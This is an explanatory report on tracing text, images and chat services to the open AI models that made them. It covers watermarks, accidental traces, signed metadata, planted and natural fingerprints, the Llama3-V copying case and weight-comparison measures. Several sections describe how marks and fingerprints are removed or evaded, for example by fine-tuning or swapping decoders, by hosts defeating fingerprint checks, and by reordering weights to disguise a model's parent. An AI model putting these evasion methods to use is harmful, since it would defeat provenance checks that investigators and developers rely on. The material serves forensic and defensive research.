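### Does any major open model carry such a mark?

No major developer appears to ship an open-weight text model with a watermark in its weights. Bakshi and colleagues have released marked copies of four popular open models, but these are useful mainly for research. The unmarked originals are public, so the copies don't meet the researchers' own condition for keeping the mark secret, and anyone who wants unmarked text can use the originals. The first draft of the EU's code on labelling AI content suggested that open-weight models should carry marks in their weights,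 according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *EU AI Act* (2025).

Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a developer had marked a model without announcing it. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect, without the key, the watermark that Anthropic says is in Claude Fable 5.1. A published test failed to find it in any of ten initial set-ups. An experiment with a local model showed one way this could happen. SynthID-Text skips the mark when a sequence of words has already occurred, and if the software also counts words in the prompt, the test's own prompt can switch the mark off exactly where the test checks for it.

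A redesigned test found an unusual pattern in Fable's word choice. The pattern was much weaker in two other Claude models, which Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Desyatirikov called the result inconclusive because Fable refused 44% of the requests and the refusals were unevenly distributed.

Having the weights wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Desyatirikov also ran the redesigned test on an open model, Qwen3-8B, reading its probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples. The model had no watermark, but its choices shifted as much as Fable's had. A model's natural tendencies can therefore look like a watermark to someone who has neither the key nor an unmarked copy of the same model to compare it with.

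If developers began marking their open models now, this would help only with new releases, because people could keep using and modifying the unmarked models already released.

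## Can images and video be traced to an open generator?

Two kinds of evidence in an image's pixels can point to an open generator: a mark that the developer trained into it, and traces that it leaves by accident. But ordinary compression often destroys the accidental traces, and a determined user can remove the mark.

Casper and colleagues list six open generators that researchers have linked to deepfakes: Stable Diffusion 1.x and FLUX for images, and Stable Video Diffusion, Wan 2.x, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video for video. None of the generators' technical reports mentions a technique for tracing the model. Casper and colleagues also report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This finding describes what offenders generally use, but doesn't identify which model made a particular image.

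Most open image generators have two main parts. The backbone starts with random noise and gradually removes it, guided by the prompt, until it has a small grid of numbers that describes the image. The decoder then converts this grid into a larger grid of pixels. An encoder does the reverse, and together with the decoder it forms an autoencoder.

LoRA add-ons greatly increase the number of possible sources. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) describes how people train them, merge them and share many of them on the site Civitai. If a base model has 100 add-ons, there are 166,750 ways to use one, two or three of them, before the user adjusts their strengths. Most of these combinations will never appear on a list of candidate models, because nobody uploads them.

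### A mark in the decoder

The original Stable Diffusion software added a watermark to each finished image, but anyone running it could switch that step off. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, trained the mark into the decoder instead. They began with two networks, one that hid a 48-bit message in an image and an extractor that learned to read it back, even after cropping or compression. They then discarded the first network and adjusted the decoder until the extractor read one chosen message, the signature, in the images it produced. The training minimised

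L = L_m + λL_i

where L_m measures how badly the extractor misreads the signature, L_i measures the visible change to the image, and λ sets the balance between them. This took about a minute on one GPU.

To test an image, the developer counts how many of the 48 extracted bits match the signature. An unmarked image should match about 24 by chance. If each bit behaves like a coin toss, about 3 in 10 million unmarked images will match 41 or more.

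The test detected 99% of unedited images at a threshold calculated to flag one unmarked image in a billion. It detected 84% after cropping to a tenth of the image, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and JPEG compression. If every user had a copy of the model with a different signature, the mark could also identify the user. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that it would identify the correct user among 100,000 for 98% of unedited images and 40% after the combined edits. If everyone downloaded the same public copy, however, the mark would identify only the release.

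### What happens when people change the generator

*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) explains that LoRA usually changes the backbone's attention layers. A mark in the decoder should therefore survive most add-ons, whereas fine-tuning a language model can erode a mark spread through its weights.

The weakness is that somebody could replace the marked decoder with an unmarked one, because the decoder is a separate part and related models often have identical or compatible autoencoders. According to *GaussMarker* (2025), a later method called AquaLoRA puts the mark in the backbone to resist people who have the model's files. (GaussMarker is unrelated to the text watermark GaussMark.)

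Fine-tuning the decoder can also remove the mark. When Fernandez and colleagues tried this, the images deteriorated before the mark became much weaker. But in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) removed it while keeping the images' visual quality. The later result matters more because one effective method makes the mark unreliable against a determined user.

Merging has a more predictable effect. Fernandez and colleagues averaged two copies with different signatures and found that the merged model kept the bits the signatures shared, while the others became random. Two random signatures share about 24 of 48 bits, so an image from the merged model would match either parent's signature on about 36, usually too few to pass a threshold of 41. But two fine-tunes of the same public release would have the same signature, so their merge should keep it.

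The maker of an add-on can mark it too. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) trains the mark and the artistic style together, which worked better than training them separately and combining them afterwards. *LoRAGuard* (2025) still detected the mark in Stable Diffusion add-ons almost every time after pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, although the images became noticeably worse. These methods could help an artist show that someone used her add-on without permission.

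As with text, a mark on an image can mislead. Fernandez and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains the extractor could erase a signature or add it to images from other sources.

### Traces that nobody planted

Many accidental traces come from how a generator enlarges an image. To turn a grid of 64 by 64 positions into 512 by 512 pixels, the decoder repeats similar calculations across the picture, which can leave a faint regular pattern. *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (Dayal, Garg and Sen, 2026) reviews earlier research that found checkerboard patterns in the output of older generators. Diffusion models also leave patterns, which vary with how they enlarge the image and schedule the removal of noise.

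These patterns are often easiest to find in the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how much of the image is broad shading and how much is rapid change between neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression and shrinking both remove much of the finest detail, so either can erase the patterns.

Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ImageAttributionBench*, measured the loss of accuracy with about 640,000 images, including output from 17 open and 14 commercial generators. They trained 13 classifiers on images from all the generators, then tested them on new images, some shrunk, compressed or blurred. In a harder test, they trained them on images of only one subject, such as cat faces, and tested them on nine others. The table shows the percentage of images the classifiers attributed correctly, on average and for two of the better ones. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

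| Test images | Average of 13 methods | Omni-DFA | DNA-Det |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90% | 97% | 93% |
| Shrunk to half size | 81% | 96% | 87% |
| Shrunk to quarter size | 60% | 79% | 56% |
| JPEG, quality 65 | 46% | 96% | 15% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 36% | 84% | 13% |
| Unfamiliar subjects | 46% | 40% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar subjects, degraded files | 24% | 32% | 27% |

Omni-DFA shows that a classifier can learn to withstand compression, but its classifier relied heavily on having seen similar subjects in training. DNA-Det handled new subjects much better but failed on compressed files. No method averaged above 50% when the subject was new and the file was degraded. If the responder's fraudulent message came with a fake portrait of a bank employee, she would need a classifier trained on portraits and on files sent through messaging apps.

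The generator may also be missing from the training data. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) reports that an earlier method was 94% accurate on generators it was trained on but scored only 61% at separating these from unknown ones, where guessing gives 50%. The paper's own method did much better on this second measure, reaching 95% in one test.

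*Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) notes that most methods need retraining when a new generator appears. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) avoids retraining by comparing the image with a library that needs only one or a few examples from each generator. An investigator can look at the closest examples, which makes the answer easier to check. But the search returns a closest example even when the library has none from the right generator, so she also needs a rule for deciding when it isn't close enough.

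### Telling derivatives of one base apart

It is easier to identify an add-on's base model than the add-on itself. *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution* (2023) tested four LoRA add-ons from Civitai for each of three popular bases: Stable Diffusion 1.5, PonyXL and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). The add-ons changed the style and content of the images, but the images' average fingerprints still resembled those of the right base. This evidence is encouraging but limited to 12 add-ons and ten images from each.

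Dayal and colleagues tried to identify the exact fine-tune that produced an image. They generated 140,000 images with SDXL and nine of its fine-tunes, using the same settings for all ten. Their classifier combines a network that recognises style with one they trained to find finer traces. It was 99% accurate on the kinds of prompt it had trained on and 89% accurate on unfamiliar kinds. Using style alone gave 88% accuracy on the familiar kinds, which means that much of the evidence could come from how the pictures look.

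Juggernaut XL and RealVis XL, which both make photorealistic images, were the hardest fine-tunes to separate. On unfamiliar prompts, the classifier attributed 15% of Juggernaut's images to RealVis and 9% of RealVis's to Juggernaut. If all ten models were equally common, an image attributed to RealVis would have come from RealVis about 80% of the time. All the files had only light JPEG compression, and the true model was always one of the ten.

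*DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces images using the generators themselves instead of training a classifier. To find the generator's family, it passes the image through each family's autoencoder twice. An image made by that family's decoder should change little on either pass. Other images tend to change more on the first pass than on the second, because the first pass forces them into a form that the decoder can produce.

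Models in a family usually share an autoencoder, so Wang and colleagues use the backbones to tell them apart. They encode the image as a grid, z₀, and add random noise, ε:

z_t = a_t z₀ + b_t ε

where a_t and b_t set the amounts of image and noise. Each candidate backbone then tries to predict the noise, and its error is

e_j = ‖ε − f_j(z_t, t, c)‖²

where f_j is the prediction of candidate j, t is the noise level and c is a caption. The true source should have the lowest error after averaging over many samples of noise and correcting for differences between the models. (Some newer generators predict a slightly different quantity, but the comparison is the same.)

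The investigator rarely knows the prompt, so another model writes a caption for the image to use instead. With these captions, attribution among five versions of Stable Diffusion 1 was 95% accurate, compared with 97% with the original prompt and 66% with no caption.

Wang and colleagues identified the right family for 92% of images and the exact model for 89%, across 24 models in six families. Their method can reject an image that fits none of the families. But after choosing a family, it must pick one of the models on its list, so it would attribute an image from a private fine-tune to a listed model in the same family.

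The investigator also needs the weights of every candidate. Comparing the five versions of Stable Diffusion 1 took about 16 seconds per image on one GPU. At that rate, checking one image against 10,000 derivatives would take about nine hours, plus the time to obtain and load them. Accuracy would probably also fall with so many candidates, as it did when Wang and colleagues added candidates to their much shorter lists.

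Compression is a more immediate obstacle. On four versions of Stable Diffusion 2, JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced accuracy from 96% to 9%. Almost all of the loss came from the family test. When the investigator already knew the family, the noise comparison still found the right model 82% of the time. A version of the family test that uses the frequency spectrum raised overall accuracy on compressed files to 35%, and from 3% to 31% in a small trial with 100 images uploaded to Facebook and downloaded again.

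### When the generator is still running

Cheung and colleagues test whether a running image service uses a known base model, that model with a LoRA add-on, or something unrelated, without needing a list of possible add-ons. They request 1,000 images from the service with the same prompt and estimate, for each image, how many independent ways its near neighbours differ from one another. The distribution of these estimates serves as the model's signature, which they compare with signatures from the base model.

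They tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, five add-ons and five other models. With a prompt typical of the base model's training data, the test usually separated relatives from unrelated models. But it wrongly classed Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a relative and an add-on trained on satellite images as unrelated. With prompts typical of each add-on's subject, it distinguished the unmodified base from every add-on except one trained on pictures of food.

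This shows that a service has modified its model, but not which add-on it uses. It also takes a lot of computation, since the comparison required 2.1 million images from the base model for each prompt. The responder couldn't use it on the single portrait in her message.

### Video

These tests all used still images, so their accuracy may not hold for Wan, HunyuanVideo or LTX-Video. An investigator might be able to combine weak traces from a video's many frames, but neighbouring frames are similar, so 100 frames provide much less evidence than 100 separate images. Video sites and messaging apps also compress uploads heavily, which could destroy the same fine detail that JPEG compression removes.

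### Signed metadata

A generator can also attach a signed record to the file. The best-known standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The record can identify the program that made the image and include edits made in other programs. Its cryptographic signature lets anyone check who signed the record and whether the image has changed since. If the responder's portrait carried a valid signature from a hosted service, she would know which company to ask for logs.

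The signature proves who made the statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many platforms remove it when they process uploads. An image without a record could be a photograph, the output of a generator that doesn't sign its images, or a signed image that has lost its record. The standard lets a watermark point to a stored copy of the record, but this works only if the watermark survives.

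Users of an open generator can turn signing off. The developer also can't safely include its signing key in a public download, because anyone could copy the key and use it to sign other images.

Unsigned metadata is sometimes more useful. Some programs for running open generators save the prompt, the random seed and the names of the model and add-ons in the image file. Anyone can delete or change this information, but the responder can check it by running the same model with the same add-ons, prompt, seed and settings. If the result is almost identical to the suspect portrait, she has strong evidence that this exact combination produced it, even if nobody uploaded the combination as a model.

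## Can a served model be identified by asking it chosen questions?

Suppose the responder finds a chat service that may have written the fraudulent message. She can question it, but the host won't show her the model's files. If B's developer prepared secret questions before releasing B, a few of them may show that the service runs B or a model made from it. She can also use questions that need no preparation by the developer, though these work best when she already has a list of suspected models.

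### Planting secret answers

To plant a fingerprint, the developer writes some questions that ordinary users are unlikely to ask, chooses an unusual answer to each, and trains B to give those answers. The developer keeps the pairs secret and releases the trained model. Later, the developer asks a suspect service the same questions and counts how many of the planted answers it gives.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced this approach for models that generate text. It normally used ten question-answer pairs. Each question contained a random string of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, along with a short instruction that marked it as a fingerprint. The answer was always ハリネズミ, the Japanese word for "hedgehog". To keep the model behaving normally, the training also included five ordinary instructions for every pair, making 60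 examples in all. This training took less than a minute on one GPU for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters.

In the most successful version, all 11 models kept all ten planted answers after fine-tuning, but checking them required the suspect model's weights. When the test used only questions, ten of the models kept just 32% to 44% of the answers. Phrasing the question as a dialogue and training the model only on the answer greatly increased that share. In a further test on 12 fine-tunes of four models, 11 gave every planted answer and the other gave 75% of them.

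### What a good fingerprint needs

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) lists five criteria for a fingerprint. Harmlessness means the fingerprint doesn't make the model worse at its normal work. Effectiveness means the marked model gives the planted answers, and reliability means other models don't. Robustness means the fingerprint still works after somebody changes the weights, the instructions around the question or the way the service picks words. Stealth means the host can't easily distinguish the secret questions from ordinary ones.

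Satisfying all five at once is hard. Questions made of random characters barely affect the model's normal work, but they look odd. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) measured this oddness as the questions' perplexity under a Llama 3 model. The Instructional Fingerprinting questions scored about 1,050, compared with 48 and 166 for two collections of ordinary instructions. A natural question with a random answer is less conspicuous, but the model has to change more to learn it and forgets it more easily.

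*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes Perinucleus, a method for planting answers that are unusual but still make sense. It starts with the opening of an ordinary sentence and ranks every possible next token by its probability under the unmarked model. It skips the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 80%, then picks one of the next three at random. For "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", the planted continuation was "as enzymes in the body". The unmarked model gave the planted tokens an average probability of 1.4%, so making it produce them required little change.

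Nasery, Hayase and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give particular answers to 1,024 questions. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the model still gave 77% of those answers, compared with 9% when the questions were natural and the answers random. During the initial training, the researchers repeatedly moved the weights back towards those of the original model and mixed in some of its ordinary text. Without these precautions, 97% of the answers survived fine-tuning, but the model's average benchmark score was 58.0 instead of 61.1.

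Researchers have planted up to 24,576 question-answer pairs in a model without a significant loss of quality. A developer might want that many because using a question to prove ownership can reveal it to the host, who can then block it, so in the worst case each question works only once.

In *MergePrint*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) planted a single question-answer pair that was meant to survive merging. They first searched for a question that already made the chosen answer more likely in the developer's model but not in the base it came from. They then trained the developer's model so that a temporary merge of the two gave that answer, even though the merge kept only a tenth of the developer's changes. Scharff and colleagues trained their merge-resistant watermark in a similar way. Because the search left little to learn, training needed only 18 steps, and the whole process took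 under ten minutes.

| Scheme | Pairs | Effect on benchmark scores | Survival after fine-tuning | Survival after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 10 | Average change of 0.9 to 1.2 points | 75–100% in its own tests, 34% in MergePrint's | Almost none when the marked model's share is 50% or less |
| Perinucleus | 1,024 in these tests | Little change for Llama 3.1 8B, about a 5% relative drop for other models | 77% | 61% at a 50% share, 11% at a 20% share |
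| MergePrint | 1 | Average change of 0.15 to 0.45 points | 100% | 93–100% at a 10% share |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the tests used different models and MergePrint's percentages count repeated attempts at one question. Yamabe and colleagues also reported the weak merging result for Instructional Fingerprinting, while Nasery, Hayase and colleagues cite earlier work that found the method fairly robust to merging. MergePrint usually survived merges of up to seven models, but its fingerprint disappeared in one such test that used a merging method called TIES.

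None of this would help much with S, and Yamabe and colleagues don't expect their fingerprint to survive distillation. A student is trained on its teacher's ordinary answers, which are unlikely ever to include the secret one.

### Could the matches be a coincidence?

Suppose B's developer asks the service 20 secret questions and gets five planted answers. Fine-tuning or merging might have erased the other 15, so this could be a real match. If an unrelated model would give each planted answer with a probability of 0.01, and the questions are independent, the chance of five or more matches is

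P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. Almost all of the total comes from exactly five matches, which can happen in 15,504 ways. The result is about 0.0000014, or one in 730,000.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed probability of 0.01. At 0.014, the average for Perinucleus answers in the unmarked model, it rises to about one in 143,000, and at 0.1 it rises to about one in 23. When Nasery, Hayase and colleagues checked other unmarked models, most gave the planted answers probabilities below 0.1 for most questions. A developer should therefore measure the rate on many unrelated models before quoting odds.

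The figure also depends on the questions being independent. Suppose the 20 questions are four questions, each worded in five ways, and a model that gives the planted answer to one wording gives it to all five. A single coincidence would then produce five matches. The chance of at least one coincidence among the four questions is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, nearly 29,000 times the original figure. Instructional Fingerprinting carries a similar risk because all ten questions have the same answer. If an unrelated model happened to answer strange strings with "hedgehog", it could match on several of them.

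Perinucleus deals with this by picking each planted answer at random from three candidates. However peculiar an unrelated model's habits are, its chance of matching any one pick is at most one in three, and the picks are independent of one another. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues use this to calculate an upper limit on the chance of m or more matches in M questions, when m is above M/3:

P ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²)

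With 20 questions, the developer would need 15 matches to lower this limit to about one in 1,000. Five matches would prove nothing by this standard, because an unrelated model could average almost seven. Picking from ten candidates instead of three would reduce the matches needed to 11, and the researchers found that this did little harm to the model.

Asking more questions helps when only a few planted answers remain. In the merge where the marked model had a 20% share, about 11% of the answers survived. Twenty questions would produce about two matches on average, and five or more only about 5% of the time. Two hundred questions would produce about 21 matches, while an unrelated model that matches 1% of the time would produce about two.

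A dishonest developer could falsely claim a rival's model as its own even when a coincidental match is very unlikely. It could question the model first, collect some of its odder answers, and later present them as planted. To prevent this, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues suggest using a secret key to determine the planted answers, so that the developer can't choose them to fit somebody else's model.

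### Questions for a model with no planted answers

Developers have released many models without planted answers. For these, an investigator can look for a natural fingerprint, a question that happens to produce an unusual answer from one model but not from others. Nasery, Contente and colleagues describe TRAP as the first method of this kind for language models. It adds a string of characters after a request for a number, then adjusts the string until the model replies with the number the investigator has chosen. The search doesn't change or harm the model, and the responder could do it herself with a downloaded copy of B.

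These questions depend on fine details of the weights, so small changes can stop them from working. In Yamabe and colleagues' tests, TRAP worked in 79% of attempts after 8-bit quantization, but never after fine-tuning. It might therefore help the responder recognise Q, although Q's 4-bit weights are a rougher copy than the 8-bit weights tested. It would probably fail to recognise F.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies a model by its answers to a set of questions, rather than by one exact answer. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different instructions and settings. The researchers began with about 50 candidate questions and selected the eight that worked best together. Some questions ask who created the model or when its training data end. Others make a harmful request to see how the model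 refuses, ask whether racism is wrong, or mix several languages.

Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications with 60 different sets of background instructions and trained a small neural network on their answers. With the eight questions, the network picked the right model from a list of 42 more than 95% of the time. It also distinguished two versions of Phi-3-medium that differed in how much text they could process at once.

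Asking a model its name is simpler, but the answer is often wrong. Openchat 3.5 claimed to be ChatGPT, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind. Pasquini and colleagues attribute such mistakes mainly to training on other models' output, and only one model they tested correctly gave its exact version. A host can also instruct its model to give a false name. A consistent wrong answer can still help identify a model. Phi-3-mini said it was GPT-4, for example, while the medium-sized versions correctly said they were Phi.

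The 95% figure is a closed-set result, so it doesn't apply if the service runs F and F isn't on the list. Nasery, Contente and colleagues criticise classifiers of this kind for being limited to a fixed list, but LLMmap also has an open-set version. It converts the answers into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database. An investigator can add a new model to the database without retraining the system. Other methods compare the whole distribution of two models' outputs instead of relying on a few revealing answers.

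### How questions exposed Llama3-V

In 2024, members of the public used a natural fingerprint to help expose a copied model. On 29 May, two Stanford undergraduates and a third developer announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. China Daily reported that Chinese internet users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. A general resemblance would have been weak evidence of copying, because the models' names suggest that both were built on Meta's Llama 3, and models with a common ancestor often behave alike.

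A much rarer ability exposed Llama3-V as a copy. ModelBest had recently taught its model, MiniCPM, to read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. Llama3-V could read them too, and Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* reports that it made the same mistakes. ModelBest confirmed the similarity on 2 June. The next day the two students apologised and said they had taken their model down, according to Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. They had admitted that its architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's.

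BestHub, a technology blog, reports that Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave identical readings for 87% of 1,000 images of bamboo slips, far more than any other pair tested. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM made 194, and both misread the same 182 images. If the mistakes had been unrelated, about 46 would have overlapped. Some images are probably hard for any model, which would increase the overlap, but that wouldn't explain why this pair agreed so much more than the others. The blog is a second-hand source, so the exact numbers are less certain than the pattern.

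The bamboo slips worked much like a planted fingerprint, because an unrelated model was unlikely to have learned to read them, and even less likely to misread them in the same way. Nasery, Contente and colleagues cite the case as a successful use of questioning to identify a model without seeing its weights. But Yicai Global also reports that the two models had the same structure and configuration file, so the questioners weren't relying on answers alone. There is also no sign that Llama3-V's developers had tried to disguise how it answered.

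### When the host wants to avoid identification

Nasery, Contente and colleagues found that a host trying to evade verification succeeded every time against eight of ten fingerprinting schemes, including Instructional Fingerprinting, Perinucleus and MergePrint. Against the other two, the host succeeded 94% and 65% of the time. These evasions caused little loss of quality for ordinary users.

The survival rates in the table above therefore apply to hosts that change a model for their own purposes, not to hosts trying to hide which model they run. A service that gives none of B's planted answers may still be running B, but if it gives 15 out of 20, the responder has strong evidence that it is, provided the developer is honest and chose the questions well. Even then, she has identified only the model that answered those questions. A service can switch models partway through a conversation, or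 may have used a different one on the day somebody wrote the fraudulent message.

EverTracer, by Xu and colleagues, is one of several newer designs intended to make evasion harder. The developer trains the model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles. The later test checks whether the suspect model predicts these texts unusually well compared with slightly altered versions, rather than looking for fixed answers. A second model, trained on similar texts, gives a baseline for the difference expected in a model that wasn't trained on the originals. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of texts the model had not been trained on, the test recognised 97% to 100% of the planted texts in models that had not been modified since that training. The questions look natural, but the test needs the probabilities behind the service's output, which a hostile host could withhold.

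*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) keeps the question-and-answer format but writes its questions in a mixture of languages that follows natural grammatical patterns. This is meant to get the questions past a host that filters out strange ones, and to preserve the answers through fine-tuning, quantization and pruning. The paper assumes that the host may know a fingerprint exists but not what form it takes. Nasery, Contente and colleagues assume a stronger opponent, a host that knows the method and lacks only the developer's secret choices.

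*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tests its design, TrFP, against a stronger opponent who knows the whole procedure and retrains the model to defeat it. The opponent used its own test inputs for the retraining. When the developer checked the model with 200 private inputs, its similarity to its source stayed above the threshold throughout the retraining. This is encouraging, but TrFP appears to compare the calculations inside the two models, so the responder couldn't use it on a service that only returns answers.

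*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it identifies a model from the internal pattern associated with refusing harmful requests. It suits cases where a regulator can demand the model or a hosting platform already has the files. The paper outlines ways to check the fingerprint without handing over the weights, including cryptographic proofs and a trusted third party, but describes them as theoretical. It also leaves deliberate evasion for future work. TrFP did well against a determined opponent, but none of these three designs has yet been shown to identify a model from questions and answers alone when the host knows the method and wants to defeat it.

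### Which member of the family is answering?

If the host isn't hiding anything and the service gives most of B's planted answers, the answers show that it runs B or a model derived from B's weights, but not which one. F would give most of them because it was fine-tuned from B's weights, and fine-tuning usually leaves many of the answers in place. M could inherit them through both its parents, and Q would probably keep nearly all of them.

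The number of planted answers a service gives is a poor guide to which related model it is running. In Nasery, Hayase and colleagues' tests, a marked model gave 99% of its planted answers before any changes and 77% after fine-tuning. Adding instructions around the questions, without changing the weights, reduced the figure from 99% to 55%. Training the model with such instructions in advance raised it to 98.5%. Without that training, a service that gave 60% of the answers could be running F, or B with a long set of instructions from the host.

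A second fingerprint can narrow the list of possible models. If F's maker had planted its own pair, both F and M might give the planted answer, while B and Q would not. Yamabe and colleagues merged two separately marked models with a third, and the merged model gave both planted answers in at least 93% of attempts. M's parents could be identified this way if the makers of both had marked their models.

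A developer that shares its model privately can also plant a different set of pairs in each recipient's copy. Recipients might compare their copies to find and avoid the differences, so Nasery, Hayase and colleagues gave each pair to a random selection of copies. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, the researchers could almost always identify at least one of three cooperating recipients once each copy held about 500 pairs. This would lead the responder to the recipient whose copy leaked, but it can't distinguish between people who downloaded a public model, because they all receive the same pairs.

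If the responder later obtained F's files, she could check whether F and the service had lost the same planted answers from B. A close match might suggest that the service runs F, but none of these studies tests this. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to erase the answers that the marked model had learned least firmly, so two unrelated fine-tunes of B could lose many of the same answers.

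## How do a model's weights reveal its parent?

Suppose the police seize the fraudster's laptop and find an unlabelled model on it. The responder now has the model's weights, so she can compare them with those of every base model she can download. If the model is F, M or Q, the comparison will usually lead her to B, unless someone has disguised the model.

### Why fine-tuning leaves the parent visible

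Fine-tuning a model B into a model F usually changes B's weights only slightly and uses much less data than the original training, so most of each weight in F comes from B. A model trained from a different random start has no such connection to B, even if it was trained on the same text, because a huge number of different sets of weights can do the same job.

Cosine similarity is the simplest way to measure the connection. If a and b are the corresponding weights of two models, written out as long lists, it is

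cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. If fine-tuning adds a change that is 5% as long as the original list and at right angles to it, the cosine is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or 0.999. For two unrelated random lists of n numbers, the cosine is typically about 1/√n away from zero, which is 0.0002 for a table of 16.8 million weights.

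HuRef, a method from 2024, compares models this way. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* tested it on derivatives of Llama 2 7B. Three fine-tunes trained on 5 million to 1.8 billion extra tokens all had a cosine of at least 0.998 with their parent. The cosine was 0.93 for a model trained on 13 billion extra tokens and 0.53 for Code Llama, which was trained on 500 billion. For Llemma, a maths model made by training Code Llama further, it was 0.51. Unrelated models in the same tests averaged only 0.03.

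Cosine similarity compares weights position by position, so it fails if the positions change. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results the layer combines. Anyone can reorder these units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, without retraining the model or changing its answers. When the researchers reordered everything they could in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the original and the reordered copy fell to 0.04 for Llama and 0.09 for Qwen. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that two models are unrelated.

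### Measures that reordering doesn't defeat

HuRef has a second score, which multiplies certain tables of weights together so that any reordering cancels out. It stayed at 1.00 in the same test. But the score seems to depend on how researchers compute it. For Code Llama and its parent, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports a score of 0.02, while *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.51.

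Another approach summarises each table instead of comparing individual weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) applies this to attention, the part of each layer that determines how much each token draws on the ones before it. The method calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each of a layer's four attention tables. These figures, plotted from the first layer to the last, form a curve for each kind of table, and the method measures how closely two models' curves correlate.

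Bin Adil and Aamir list these curves among the signals that reordering or rotating the weights would defeat. That seems too pessimistic, because reordering a table can't change its standard deviation, and a rotation should barely affect it. But somebody could change the curves without changing the model's behaviour, by rescaling linked tables so that the effects cancel out. The curves also contain little information, since a model with 48 layers has only 48 points for each kind of table.

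Singular values keep more detail. A table of weights stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts, listed from largest to smallest. Neither reordering nor rotation changes them. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses singular values to distinguish model families and sizes. It uses the directions of stretching to distinguish close relatives, because models built and trained the same way can have similar singular values by coincidence. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared several methods on small GPT-2 models with known parents. Cosine similarity ranked every related pair above every unrelated one, but singular values ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 73% of the time.

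Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the measures can be informative when their results conflict. If the laptop's model has a low cosine similarity to B but almost the same singular values, someone may have rearranged the weights to hide where they came from.

### Comparing what happens inside the models

An investigator can also run both models on the same inputs and compare their internal activity. One method, REEF, uses 200 questions and records each model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. For each model, it makes a table showing how similar the hidden states are for every pair of questions. It then compares the two tables using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Reordering a model's hidden units doesn't change its table. Code Llama and Llemma each had a CKA score above 0.99 with Llama 2.

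REEF also gives high scores to unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* found that unrelated pairs averaged 0.73, and all 672 scored above the usual threshold of 0.5. Part of the cause is a statistical bias. Two lists of thousands of random numbers are almost always nearly at right angles, so in both models each question's hidden state resembles only itself, which makes the models' similarity tables look alike. With 200 questions and 8,192 numbers per hidden state, two sets of pure noise scored 0.976. A corrected formula reduced that score to 0.001.

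Even after the bias is corrected, separately trained models can look related. Seven such models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another, compared with an average of 0.46 when the researchers replaced their weights with random values. Models trained on similar text apparently represent it in similar ways. One small Qwen3 model was slightly closer to a Qwen2.5 model that it didn't come from than to its own fine-tune.

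Zhang and colleagues' method, AttnDiff, measures how a model's attention shifts when changing one word alters the meaning of a sentence, such as when "parallel lines never intersect" becomes "parallel lines always intersect". It uses 60 such sentence pairs and keeps the three largest singular values of the shift in each part of the attention mechanism. Derivatives of Llama 2 scored at least 0.98 after fine-tuning or pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller.

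AttnDiff's results for unrelated models are less clear. Zhang and colleagues report scores below 0.22 for them, but their larger test implies that 8 of 33 unrelated models scored above 0.25. A threshold of 0.90 produced no false matches but missed 8 of 36 relatives. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* found an average score of 0.75 for unrelated pairs. An investigator therefore can't assume that a published threshold will work with her own software and models.

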